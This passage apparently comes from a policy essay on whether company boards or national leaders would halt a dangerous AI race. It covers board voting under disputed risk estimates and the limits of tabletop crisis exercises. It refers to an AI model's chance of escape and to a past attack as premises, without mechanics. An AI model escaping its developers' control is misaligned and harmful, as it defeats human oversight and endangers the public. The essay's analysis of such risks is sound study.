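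Stopping also requires enough directors to agree. Imagine a board of ten in which six members put the risk at 2% and four put it at 22%. Their average estimate is 10%. If all ten believed 10%, they would stop unanimously, provided OpenAI's model was half as risky. Instead, they vote 6–4 to continue. Majority voting helps against the unilateralist's curse because it stops one reckless member from acting for the group, but it also lets a confident majority overrule a worried minority that may be right. Requiring a supermajority to continue would have stopped this board.

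Real directors would probably disagree at least that much. The post lists reasons why they would never see the situation so clearly: nobody knows exactly what rivals are doing, no alarm sounds when training becomes dangerous, and engineers' warnings may not reach the board. Warnings at OpenAI stalled in much the same way before the Hugging Face attack. There is also no established way to calculate the chance of escape, so a director who disliked the 50% figure could easily question it.

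The last premise is that the board can act, but Alphabet's two controlling founders could replace directors who ordered a halt. So in practice, the argument is largely about whether the founders would stop.

A board would probably stop if its members agreed that disaster was very likely, believed that stopping would help, and had the founders' support. If so, better evidence could change a board's decision without any new law. But this offers little reassurance about what a board would do when facing a disputed 10% risk.

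### How far can anyone trust a game?

Players in a game lose nothing when their imaginary country loses. A real president who stopped the race might lose an election, and a real chief executive might lose a fortune or the company, so halting is probably easier in a game than in life. But gambling is also easier in a game, because nobody dies if the gamble fails and some people enjoy trying to win. It is hard to know which effect is stronger.

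The results also depend on who plays. People who choose to play a game about AI catastrophe may be unusually worried about it, or unusually well informed. RAND has tried to find players closer to the people who would decide. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. Such officials know how their governments work in a crisis, but they aren't the ministers who would have to answer for the decision.

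Designers of crisis exercises build in their own views, sometimes openly. One exercise from the AI Futures Project gave the United States a president who was far more worried and competent than its designers expected a real one to be, and who led an international agreement to pause. A game like that can test whether the agreement would work but not whether a president would seek one. In a RAND exercise, the players discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared. Truman's choices were similarly limited in 1950, when nobody offered him a test ban as an option.

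Kokotajlo and colleagues used their exercises to help write *AI 2027*, and later players have started from its assumptions. A game that ends the way the scenario did is therefore not independent confirmation of it.

Small samples make it even harder to estimate how often leaders would stop. Even if groups chose to race only 61% of the time, all six groups in an exercise would do so by chance about once in twenty exercises. Girven, also of RAND, counted 52 runs of its exercises, but they were spread over nine scenarios. More runs would help only with the sampling problem, because even a thousand games with the wrong players would be little evidence of what a president would do.

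Games would be more informative if researchers ran the same crisis many times and changed one thing each time, such as whether the rival was two months behind or twelve. If groups stopped much more often with the longer lead, that would be decent evidence that the size of a lead affects the decision, even if the rate of stopping was unrealistic. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of each scenario. For now, RAND uses the exercises to learn what information and plans a government would wish it had prepared, which doesn't require the players to behave exactly like real leaders.

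Scenarios can also influence the decisions they describe. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. A leader who remembers the racing ending may take a safety team's warning more seriously, while one who mostly remembers that China was two months behind may be less willing to stop.
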